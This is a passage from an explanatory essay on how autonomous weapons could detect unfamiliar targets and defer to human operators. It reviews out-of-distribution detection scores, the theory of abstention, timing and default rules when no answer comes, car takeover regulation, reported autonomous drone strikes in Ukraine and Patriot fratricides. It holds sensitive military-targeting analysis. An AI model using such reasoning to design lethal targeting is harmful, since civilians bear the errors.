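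ASH deletes a large part of a network's internal signals and simplifies the rest before computing the scores. The last row adds a training method that mixes clean photographs with altered versions of them, and its near score of 82.2 was the best in the comparison. Measuring distance from the training data did worse on the near objects than reading off the top probability, even though it ought to suit unfamiliar objects.

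No method scored best on every collection, and a method that scores best on one network can fail on another. The scores for ASH come from an older type of network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on a newer type, the Swin transformer, ASH averaged 45 across the same five collections, slightly worse than guessing. If a manufacturer upgraded a drone's classifier but kept the old detector, the alarm could go off more readily for tanks, which the classifier was trained to recognize, than for objects it had never seen.

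Larger models with broader training help to some extent. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, beat the ordinary classifier throughout. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, was clearly better on far novelties but not on near ones. They cautioned that few detection methods of the time worked with CLIP, so its results might improve. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) develops a method for CLIP-like models that compares each picture with descriptions of things outside the known categories. The method scores 96.7 on textures but only 84.2 on NINCO, the hand-picked near collection.

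### What a good score leaves behind

AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, but a drone has to use one, so an AUROC of 95 does not mean that the detector misses one novelty in twenty. The table below shows the share of unfamiliar vehicles that a detector misses when the army is willing to refer 5 per cent or 1 per cent of the familiar ones. It assumes that the novelty scores of familiar and unfamiliar vehicles follow two bell curves of equal width.

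| AUROC | Missed if 5% of familiar vehicles are referred | Missed if 1% are referred |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 71% | 89% |
| 90 | 43% | 70% |
| 95 | 25% | 50% |
| 99 | 5% | 17% |

Real scores can be worse than the bell curves suggest. Hein and colleagues' ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 86 on the CIFAR-100 photographs. If its scores had followed bell curves, it would have missed 56 per cent of the photographs at the 5 per cent setting, but it missed 71.5 per cent.

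Researchers often report FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate), but they use the name for two different measures. Hein and colleagues set the threshold to keep 95 per cent of familiar images and count the novel ones that the detector misses. Zhang and colleagues set it to catch 95 per cent of novel images and count the familiar ones that the detector wrongly flags. A weapons designer can use only the first to predict performance, because setting the threshold the second way requires a sample of the novelties. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), a benchmark whose novelties come from ImageNet's own validation photographs, sets the threshold on familiar data.

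On NINCO, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports an AUROC of 84.2 and an FPR@95 of 61 per cent. Depending on how FPR@95 is defined, this means either that 61 of every 100 unfamiliar objects would get past the detector, or that it would have to query 61 of every 100 familiar objects to catch 95 of every 100 unfamiliar ones. Neither rate would be tolerable in a weapon. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the same method made no errors on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-100 photographs its FPR@95 was 37 per cent, even with an AUROC of 91.8.

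As a rough illustration, suppose the drone encounters 990 enemy vehicles of known types and 10 civilian vehicles of types that were absent from its training data, which its software labels as targets. The army fits a detector with an AUROC of 78, typical for new objects that resemble known ones, and sets it so that the drone needlessly asks a human about 5 per cent of the known vehicles. The drone would then ask about roughly 50 of the enemy vehicles and three of the civilian ones, and attack the other seven civilian vehicles.

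With the penalties used earlier, 1,000 for a wrongful strike and 1 for a question, those seven attacks add up to about 7,000. Asking a reliable operator about every vehicle would add up to 1,000. With an AUROC of 95, the drone would still attack two or three of the ten, so asking about every vehicle would still carry a lower penalty. The weaker detector is worth using only if fewer than about one vehicle in 750 is of this unfamiliar civilian kind. An army can't show that they are this rare, because it would have to count vehicles it hasn't thought of.

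### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that tuning cannot fix the most popular detectors. These detectors infer novelty either from high uncertainty or from distance from the training data, but neither is the same as novelty.

The drone can flag familiar objects and miss new ones. A tank half hidden in dust gets an uncertain score although tanks are familiar, and a tank photographed from a rare angle may be far from every stored example. Neither check flags the bulldozer, which is new. Li and colleagues describe these errors as irreducible. Combining the two signals doesn't remove them, and neither do larger models and more data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, or training on sample outliers. Li and colleagues also find that models that estimate how probable an image is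 have fundamental limitations of their own.

No direct rebuttal of the paper seems to have appeared. Part of the criticism matters less for a doubt protocol, because the army needs to know whether the software's label is wrong, not necessarily whether the vehicle is novel. It is sensible for a weapon to refer the tank in the dust to a human, even though a novelty detector would be wrong to flag it. The other part, that a novel vehicle can get a confident label, is as serious for a weapon as for any other system, because this is the kind of case that leads to a wrongful attack.

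*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) identifies four separate fields that try to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own measures and baselines, which makes it hard to tell which approach works best. It also criticizes much of this research for expecting failures to come from new categories. Classifiers also fail on familiar categories when conditions change, and the paper argues that ignoring these failures is unrealistic for most applications.

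In one test, Zhang and colleagues added altered photographs of familiar objects, some damaged and some in a different artistic style, and counted them as familiar. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near novelties because they flagged many of the altered photographs as novel. The AUROC for top probability fell from 76.0 to 60.8. Zhang and colleagues consider this flagging a fault because a person would still recognise a blurry dog.

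But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76 to 54 per cent in that test, so many of the supposed false alarms would have stopped a wrong answer. A weapons tester who copied the benchmark's scoring would penalise a detector for rejecting the classifier's answers in fog, even when those answers were wrong. If the test includes unfamiliar vehicles as well as bad weather, the score from the risk-coverage curve is better for this purpose because it counts wrong decisions whatever their cause.

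### What mathematicians have proved

Theorists have asked whether a system that has seen only familiar inputs could ever learn to detect all others. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a condition that has to hold:

best risk on the mixture = (1 − π) × best risk on familiar inputs + π × best risk on novel inputs

Here π is the share of inputs that are novel, and each "best" is the lowest error that any available rule can reach. A rule that calls everything novel makes no errors on novel inputs, so if that rule is available, the last term is zero. The equation then holds only if a single rule can catch every novel input and do no worse on familiar inputs than a rule designed for those alone. No rule can do both if a grainy image could show either an armoured carrier or a plated bulldozer. The system has to compromise between the two kinds of error, and it has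 no novel examples to help it find the right compromise.

Detecting novel inputs is not much easier when they never overlap with familiar ones. In one such setting, the paper proves that detection is learnable only if the system can represent every possible rule, except possibly the one that labels every input novel. This is because, for any rule the system can't represent, some arrangement of familiar and novel inputs requires exactly that rule, and no practical classifier can represent every rule.

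Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these impossibility results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish two meanings of "learnable". Under uniform learnability, a fixed amount of data is enough in every situation. Under non-uniform learnability, the amount needed is always finite but can depend on the situation. Several of the impossibility results become positive under the second meaning, and they provide algorithms for the cases where detection can be learned. This is a real advance for theory, but it is less useful to an army, which doesn't know what situation the drone will meet and so can't tell when it has collected enough pictures.

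Another approach forbids mistakes instead of trying to recognise novelty. In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh describe a framework in which a learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know" and then receive the right answer. They designed it for settings where the learner's actions affect which examples it encounters. The aim is to limit how often the learner says "I don't know".

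Avoiding every mistake can require many more questions than the number of mistakes avoided. Suppose a drone starts with 1,000 candidate rules for what counts as a target, one of which is correct. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free classifier, it acts only when all the remaining rules agree, but when they disagree it asks a human, and each answer eliminates at least one rule. It never makes a mistake, and it asks at most 999 questions. If it never asked and followed the majority of the remaining rules instead, each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it would make fewer than ten mistakes. Avoiding those few mistakes can therefore take hundreds of questions, which many armies would accept if each mistake were a wrongful attack.

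This guarantee holds even when new vehicles don't resemble earlier ones, which is what a doubt protocol needs. But the list of candidate rules must include the correct one, and every answer the operator gives must be true. A neural network amounts to an enormous family of rules, so this way of counting gives no useful limit on the number of questions. And if an operator guesses wrong about a bulldozer, the learner discards the correct rule and cannot recover it.

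*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a small rate of error and obtains a guarantee that holds for any test cases, even ones an adversary chose with full knowledge of the system. Its algorithm takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test cases, and produces a classifier that can abstain. The classifier is guaranteed to make few errors on the test cases and to seldom abstain on cases like the training examples. No such guarantee existed before, even for rules as simple as an interval on a line.

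A simple example shows why abstaining helps. Suppose that targets are the vehicles whose weight lies in some range. The targets in the training data weigh from 40 to 60 tonnes, and all the other vehicles weigh less than 15. Some ranges that fit this data include a 25-tonne bulldozer and others don't, so the system should abstain on it. The system can safely classify a 50-tonne vehicle, even one an enemy chose to confuse it, because every range that fits the data includes 50 tonnes.

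The guarantee has three limitations. First, the correct rule must belong to a known class of limited complexity, so the example fails if targets aren't really defined by weight. (Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where no rule fits perfectly.) Second, the guarantee that the system will rarely abstain applies only to familiar cases, so the system may refer every new case to a human. Third, the basic version needs all the test cases before it can answer any of them.

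An army could partly meet that last requirement by flying an unarmed drone over the valley, collecting unlabelled pictures of the traffic and using them to decide where the armed drone must abstain. This would be a sensible precaution regardless of the theory, because it might reveal the plated bulldozers. But the pictures would only show the traffic on the day of the survey, and a villager could weld steel plate to a bulldozer the next morning.

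### Radar images of vehicles

Everyday photographs poorly represent what a weapon's sensors record. Published tests on radar images of vehicles often use MSTAR, a public collection that covers ten vehicle types. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trains on seven of them and uses the other three as unknown targets. It finds that methods that classify the known types more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting the unknown ones.

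This test is about as close as public research comes to the farm road, but it holds back the wrong vehicles to measure the danger to civilians. The seven known types include a bulldozer, the D7. The three held back, the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72, are all armoured fighting vehicles. They are good examples of near novelties, since the training set includes the older BTR-60 and T-62. But a system that fails this test has failed to notice an unfamiliar enemy vehicle, which it would usually be lawful to attack. To measure the danger to civilians, researchers could use the same images but train the system on the fighting vehicles and hold back the bulldozer and the lorry.

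Radar also makes familiar vehicles look unfamiliar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) pairs real MSTAR images with careful simulations of the same ten vehicle types. An army may have to train on simulations because it can't easily collect images of an enemy's newest vehicles. The paper adds real images of two of the types from a steeper angle, at which a vehicle casts a shorter radar shadow and its signature can change. This design can distinguish a detector that reacts to new vehicles from one that reacts to a new viewpoint.

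Other radar studies test tasks less like classification. *GEPC* (2026) treats images of empty sea as familiar and any image containing a ship as novel, using a model not trained on radar. A detector like this can find an object where there should be none, but a busy road always has objects on it, and the system needs to identify what kind they are. *OSAD* (2024) deals with aircraft and is closer to what a doubt protocol needs, because it allows for aircraft types missing from the training data.

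No comparable public test with vehicle types held back seems to exist for infrared images, which many weapons rely on at night. None of the radar studies includes a civilian vehicle modified for protection or an enemy trying to deceive the sensors, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a novelty detector gives an attacker one more component to fool. Weapons programmes may have better unpublished evidence. The published studies don't measure how often a trigger would fire for a vehicle like the one on the farm road, and the results for similar-looking photographs suggest that it would often fail to fire.

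## What should the system do while it waits, and if nobody answers?

Suppose that this time the drone's novelty detector flags the vehicle on the farm road, and the software withholds the attack. The drone is still armed, its battery is draining, and the people below may be enemy engineers or a family on a trailer. Somebody must already have decided how the drone waits, what it asks the operator, and what it does if he never answers.

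### Ways to wait

The drone can stay where it is and keep watching. This is safe as long as the enemy can't reach it and the vehicle isn't about to hurt anyone, but the vehicle may drive somewhere more crowded. Watching also achieves little if every new picture comes from the same angle that left the software uncertain.

Moving to a better position can resolve doubt that comes from dust or a bad angle. A view from the side may show the operator a trailer full of people, even though the software still has no category for plated bulldozers. But flying lower makes a drone easier to shoot down, and people who hear it may run or swerve off the road, which can make them look like soldiers.

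When the drone withdraws, it flies to a waiting area away from the vehicle and from houses while it waits for an answer. This makes sense when the drone is under fire, or when it has to climb back to where its radio last worked. But it may lose sight of the vehicle. If the operator then approves an attack, the drone has to find that same vehicle again, not a similar one on the same road.

If the drone aborts, it gives up on this vehicle altogether, although it may look for others. This is the safest choice for whoever is in the vehicle, but the army has to accept that if they are enemy engineers, they may go on to lay mines or clear a path for tanks.

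Disarming makes the explosive safe, so a crash or landing doesn't set it off. A drone should disarm once it can no longer complete its task, and preferably before it flies home over houses. The army then usually can't use the weapon on that flight, and the enemy may recover it intact. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposes rules under which an autonomous weapon that can no longer move should disarm itself, and others under which it should destroy itself. His design handles such contradictions by waiting for fresh sensor data, which a ground robot has time to do but a drone with a dead engine doesn't.

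### Six minutes on the farm road

The numbers in this sequence are invented. The vehicle is 1,200 metres from the first houses of a village and moves at 9 kilometres an hour. The commander has banned strikes within 300 metres of any house, so the vehicle will reach the protected zone in six minutes. A dive takes 20 seconds, and the designers have added a 10-second margin. An answer is therefore useful only if it arrives within five and a half minutes.

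| Time | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The software scores the vehicle 0.97 for "armoured carrier", but the novelty detector fires. The drone withholds the attack and keeps tracking. |
| 0:10 | It starts moving round to the vehicle's side. |
| 0:45 | From the side, the scores are 0.71 for "armoured carrier" and 0.24 for "lorry". The drone sends its message. |
| 2:00 | It has no answer, so it repeats the message and copies in a second operator. |
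| 5:30 | The question expires. The drone aborts, stores its record and flies to the waiting area. |
| 6:00 | The vehicle enters the protected zone. |

If an operator approves the attack at 5:45, the drone must ignore the approval, because it would hit the vehicle at 6:05, when the vehicle is inside the zone. Designers can easily overlook this. A radio message may arrive late, and a drone that obeys any approval it receives will act on a judgement about a situation that has since changed.

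An approval at 3:00 is in time, but it should cover only this vehicle. If the drone loses sight of it behind a barn, the approval should lapse. People on the trailer may first become visible during the dive, when the camera gets its best view. The drone has no time to ask again then, so any new doubt should make it pull out.

### What to put in the message

The operator has four minutes and 45 seconds from the first message to respond, and he is probably busy with other work. The message should include pictures of the vehicle from the front and the side, a wider picture that shows the road and the village, and the possible classifications: an armoured carrier, a lorry, or a type that is new to the software. He also needs to know that the drone has detected no gun and that the vehicle is pulling a trailer.

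The operator needs to know the reason for the doubt so he can decide whether to order another pass or rely on what he knows about farm machinery. Finally, he needs to know how much time is left and what the drone will do if he doesn't answer. If he knows that the drone will leave at 5:30, he can safely take four minutes to think, or decide that he doesn't know and do nothing.

Musandu's design includes a data packet that covers some of this. For each target, it records a time-stamp, the sensor results, the weapon's remaining fuel, and the other targets and friendly systems nearby. It can label a target "undetermined" as well as hostile, friendly or neutral, which an ordinary classifier can't do. None of the fields he lists records why a target is undetermined.

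A screen might instead show one picture, the label "armoured carrier" and the question "confirm?". The operator then has to think of the alternatives himself, and nothing on the screen suggests that there are any. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) describes how people reasoning quickly and automatically build a story from whatever is in view. In its example, a hurried observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles. An operator who has just read "armoured carrier" will see armour plate and tracks in much the same way.

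ICRAC ranks human control in five levels and rejects the one at which a computer proposes a target and a human approves it. It cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators at this level were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. A doubt protocol with a "confirm?" prompt would handle its hardest cases in the same way. ICRAC thinks a choice among several suggested targets could be acceptable if the operator has time to deliberate, but warns that people tend to accept whatever is at the top of a ranked list. Showing rival classifications with scores has the same problem, because operators may treat a score such as 0.71 as an answer. Designers could reduce it by showing the pictures first and the scores only when the operator asks for them.

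"Confirm?" is also ambiguous. An operator may agree that the vehicle is an armoured carrier without considering whether its crew is trying to surrender. The message should contain separate questions about what the vehicle is and whether to attack it, and the operator should be able to answer "I can't tell."

### The default on silence

A human may not reply even to a perfect message. The drone can then either hold unless a human approves or act unless a human vetoes. This choice affects who dies when the system works badly more than any other part of the protocol does.

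The table uses the earlier example of 20 doubtful vehicles, 12 military and 8 civilian, and an operator who judges nine in ten correctly. It shows how many vehicles the drone destroys on average, depending on how many questions the operator answers in time.

| Questions answered | Hold unless approved | Act unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.8 military, 0.8 civilian | 10.8 military, 0.8 civilian |
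| Half | 5.4 military, 0.4 civilian | 11.4 military, 4.4 civilian |
| None | None | 12 military, 8 civilian |

Holding fire and attacking are equally good defaults when the operator always answers. As the link gets worse or the operator gets busier, drones that hold fire by default miss more targets, and drones that attack by default kill more civilians. An army notices when its drones keep coming back without having attacked anything, and it has a reason to hire operators and fix radios. It may not notice the dead civilians, because nobody was looking at the screen.

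The top row makes the veto look better than it is, because it assumes that the operator judges as well under a veto as he does when the drone waits for him. ICRAC argues that he won't under time pressure. It also objects that a weapon that attacks unless somebody intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. This objection is hard to answer in doubtful cases, because the operator's silence doesn't remove the doubt that led the drone to query him.

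Holding fire by default answers ICRAC's objection to the veto, but ICRAC also rejects any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. A drone with a doubt protocol still does that in every case it classifies as clear.

The penalties would let the army act on silence in slightly more cases than ICRAC would. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 for a wrongful strike and 20 for a lost target, attacking all 20 vehicles adds up to 8,000 and sparing them all adds up to 240. Attacking without a reply carries the lower penalty only above the break-even probability of about 0.98. A drone with a threshold of 0.999 would still ask about vehicles between 0.98 and 0.999, and an engineer might want it to attack them when nobody replies. But the drone's probabilities would have to be reliable for the vehicles it was unsure about, and tests on unfamiliar inputs give little reason to think they are.

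### When waiting is the danger

A warship under missile attack is the strongest case for letting a system act when nobody answers. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If the ship has to fire while the missile is at least 6 kilometres away, the crew has 30 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and reply. Holding fire is not a safe default here because the missile may kill the crew.

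Most existing autonomous weapons do this kind of work. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a count of 49 systems that meet its definition and says they mainly protect ships, bases and territory from incoming projectiles. Crews mostly switch on the autonomous modes for limited periods, and the vast majority of the systems stay in one place. The ICRC also says that to keep control of such a system, a supervisor must understand the situation and have enough time and a means to intervene. A crew with 30 seconds may understand the situation and have a means to intervene, but not enough time.

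In this case a human still made a decision, but earlier, when the captain judged that an attack was likely and that few civilians were near, and turned on the automatic mode. The missile's behaviour is also good evidence of what it is, because very few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship. The farm road had neither that earlier judgment nor such clear evidence, and the drone searched for targets among people it had no information about.

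A weapon's defensive purpose doesn't always justify letting it fire automatically. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq were defensive too. When the stakes are reversed, so that losing the ship would be five times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft, firing has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in six. A captain who followed that rule could shoot at objects that were probably harmless. Automatic fire is easier to justify when the system fires only at objects with the speed and course of a missile, and when the captain turns it off as soon as the threat has passed.

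Some cases fall between the ship and the farm road, such as an unidentified armoured vehicle driving towards a platoon. Soldiers may die if the system waits, but they may also be able to take cover or fire a warning shot. A threat to a drone circling above is less urgent, because an army can replace a drone.

### How a car does it

Civilian regulators have had to specify in detail what a system does when nobody answers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself within its lane. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour, and the limit rose to 130 in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

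The car must recognise every situation that it has to hand back to the driver. The manufacturer has to declare the types in advance, which can include roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. On detecting one, the car issues a takeover request, keeps driving and blanks any film or game on its built-in screens. If the driver doesn't respond, it must escalate the warning within four seconds. No sooner than ten seconds after the request, it begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, turning on its hazard lights and braking to a standstill in the safest place it can reach.

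At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Under the regulation, braking should be no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the driver doesn't respond, the car therefore travels at least 520 metres before it stops. For a planned event, such as its motorway exit, the car has to ask early enough to stop before it gets there. The drone's deadline of five and a half minutes came from the same kind of calculation, working backwards from the protected zone.

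The car checks that a driver is available before it needs one, a practice that would transfer well to weapons. If it hasn't detected at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it starts a takeover request. A drone could likewise check every few seconds that an operator is present and turn back if nobody is there.

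A driver who grabs the wheel during a takeover request hasn't necessarily answered it. The car's automated system stays on unless it also confirms that he is attentive or he overrides the steering, brakes or accelerator. The US directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, sets no standard for an operator's input. After a minimum-risk stop, the car doesn't set off again by itself. Likewise, a drone that has aborted an attack shouldn't resume it just because the next picture scores 0.96.

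The comparison between cars and weapons fails in emergencies. When a collision is imminent, the car brakes as hard as necessary without asking anyone. It can do this because braking is close to what it would do if nobody answered. A weapon's emergency action is to fire, which is the opposite of its safe default.

Stopping is also easier for a car than for a drone or a missile. The road supports it, it carries no warhead, and other drivers generally try to avoid it. Even so, a stationary car on a motorway isn't safe, and the regulation requires only the greatest reduction of risk achievable in the circumstances. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, where people may be shooting at it, and when its battery runs out it comes down with its explosive. A missile in the last second of its flight may be unable to reach anywhere harmless. An armed robot on the ground is more like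 the car, since it can stand still and hold its fire.

Regulators have since moved on to fully driverless cars. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for these systems on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety systems over a vehicle's whole life, meet credibility standards for their tests and monitor the vehicles on the road. The manufacturer has to show beforehand that the system can manage without a driver to ask.

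### When the link is gone

Jamming can make deferral impossible. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russian electronic warfare can jam or falsify the navigation of attack drones more than 50 kilometres behind the front (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). The ministry's remedy is onboard software that identifies and engages targets and recognises decoys.

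A drone can resist jamming without choosing its own target, as Outlook India points out. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones wait for an operator to select an incoming drone and order the attack, then fly the interception themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia's Tyuvik drones in similar terms, based on their developers' claims. In this design, a human resolves any doubt about the target before the link fails. The software only has to keep following the same object, and should abort if it loses track of it.

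A drone that hunts beyond radio range can't consult a human, so its doubt protocol is only a rule for leaving doubtful vehicles alone. That rule works only if the drone detects its own uncertainty, which it often fails to do when an unfamiliar vehicle resembles familiar ones. A commander who expects jamming should therefore set a higher confidence threshold for attacking, shorten the list of targets, and restrict the drone to an area without civilians. But the pressure is toward looser limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose the target, and that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose for themselves when jamming cuts them off.

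Two accounts published in 2026 describe drones that did so and killed people. The first comes from an interview in New Scientist on 10 June, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters attacked whatever they found in a given area. The test took place near the town of Chasiv Yar, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

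The account rests on his word, and he has an interest in what people believe about Ukrainian drones. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, and Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Nobody watched the attack, because the drones sent back no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. If the account is accurate, the drones did the opposite of what a doubt protocol requires, and the army could only infer what they had attacked.

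The second account has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been choosing its own target, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. The attack involved about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage, with terrain images and unencrypted code that they said showed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

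The code is the important evidence, because a missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* treats the missing antenna as only one indication. Ukrainian officials and specialists made the assessment, and Russia hasn't publicly confirmed it. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of recovered modules showed its product, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

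On this account, the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose the aim point, probably propane tanks. Before reaching them, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. So the deaths are not evidence that the software misidentified anything, and a doubt protocol for targets would not have prevented them. They show that an armed drone is dangerous to everyone along its route, including while it waits or withdraws. This drone also had no antenna, so it couldn't have asked a human about anything, and its only protocol was whatever its programmers had set it to do without an answer.

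### Opponents who create doubt

Under a hold-unless-approved default, an enemy can protect a vehicle by making it look strange. If he welds a farm trailer's sides onto an armoured carrier and jams the radio, the drone will flag the carrier as uncertain, receive no reply from its operator and leave. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways an adversary can distort what an AI system observes. This is a serious military objection to the default, because sheet metal is much cheaper than a drone. If the radio still works, the disguise only delays the attack, unless the enemy creates more doubtful cases than the operators can handle.

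Changing the default to "attack" would defeat the trick, but only because the system would attack every odd-looking vehicle, including the villagers' bulldozer. Near civilians, the army therefore has to accept that some disguised targets will escape. The law already requires this of soldiers. Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses, and although pretending to be a civilian in order to kill is a crime, it doesn't release the other side from its duties towards real civilians. With the penalties used above, sparing 50 disguised carriers carries no greater total penalty than one wrongful strike.

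The reply is weaker where there are no civilians to protect. On the open sea or an emptied stretch of front, an odd-looking vehicle is more likely to be a disguised military one, and a commander can lower the threshold without putting many innocent people at risk. But the commander needs good evidence that the area is empty, since the enemy may have disguised its vehicles as civilian ones because civilians still use the road.

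Civilians can also make a drone uncertain. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Tom's Hardware, the defences include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting can protect the people nearby only if a drone that fails to recognise its target does not pick the next most similar object instead.

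## Does the human decide well once asked?

Many of the calculations so far assume an operator who judges nine vehicles in ten correctly. Real operators may do much worse. They can accept the machine's suggestion too readily, lack the information they need to judge it, or receive more questions than they can answer. The first two problems contributed to the deaths of airmen in the Iraq war in 2003, and the third left driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco in December 2025.

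### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

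The symbol appeared because the descending Tornado fitted the computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered the many types that exist worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft didn't reply because its friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the airmen didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

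The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

It also found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have produced new evidence, just as a drone can get new evidence by circling round to photograph a vehicle from the side. But the crew believed the missile was aimed at them, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation concluded they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within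 the rules.

The RAF inquiry made 12 recommendations. The published ones include closer airspace coordination and research into how the friend-or-foe equipment fails. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added a check of the equipment after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. These measures would give a crew better evidence, but they would not change how readily the crew trusts the screen.

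### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the investigation. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

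The summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of procedure and quotes their view that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile". Neither report states how many seconds the staff had.

Two reports are much stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. Suppose the odds that a track is a missile start at 1:10, and one battery's report multiplies them by ten, making them even. A second, independent report would raise them to 10:1. But if the second Patriot battery makes every error the first one makes, its report adds nothing and the odds stay even. The operators at Karbala seem to have treated a repeated error as confirmation.

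The same thing could happen on the farm road, where the drone copies in a second operator after two minutes. If both operators look at the same picture and the second can see the first's answer, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The second operator should answer before seeing the first's answer, and preferably use different information.

### Why the crews trusted the screen

Researchers call over-reliance on a machine *automation bias*. It can make people stop monitoring the machine properly or follow its recommendations without thinking. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, who worked for the Army Research Laboratory, traces the two shootdowns to this bias, and the bias to decisions that the army and its contractors had made years before. MANPRINT is the army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

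American batteries fired at eleven objects during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, records some 41,000 coalition flights during those 30 days. That is about one fatal mistake per 20,000 flights, but there were so few enemy missiles that even this low rate accounted for a large share of the engagements, as in Trumbull's district full of school buses. The one-in-20,000 rate is rough, since many flights never passed near a Patriot and others passed several.

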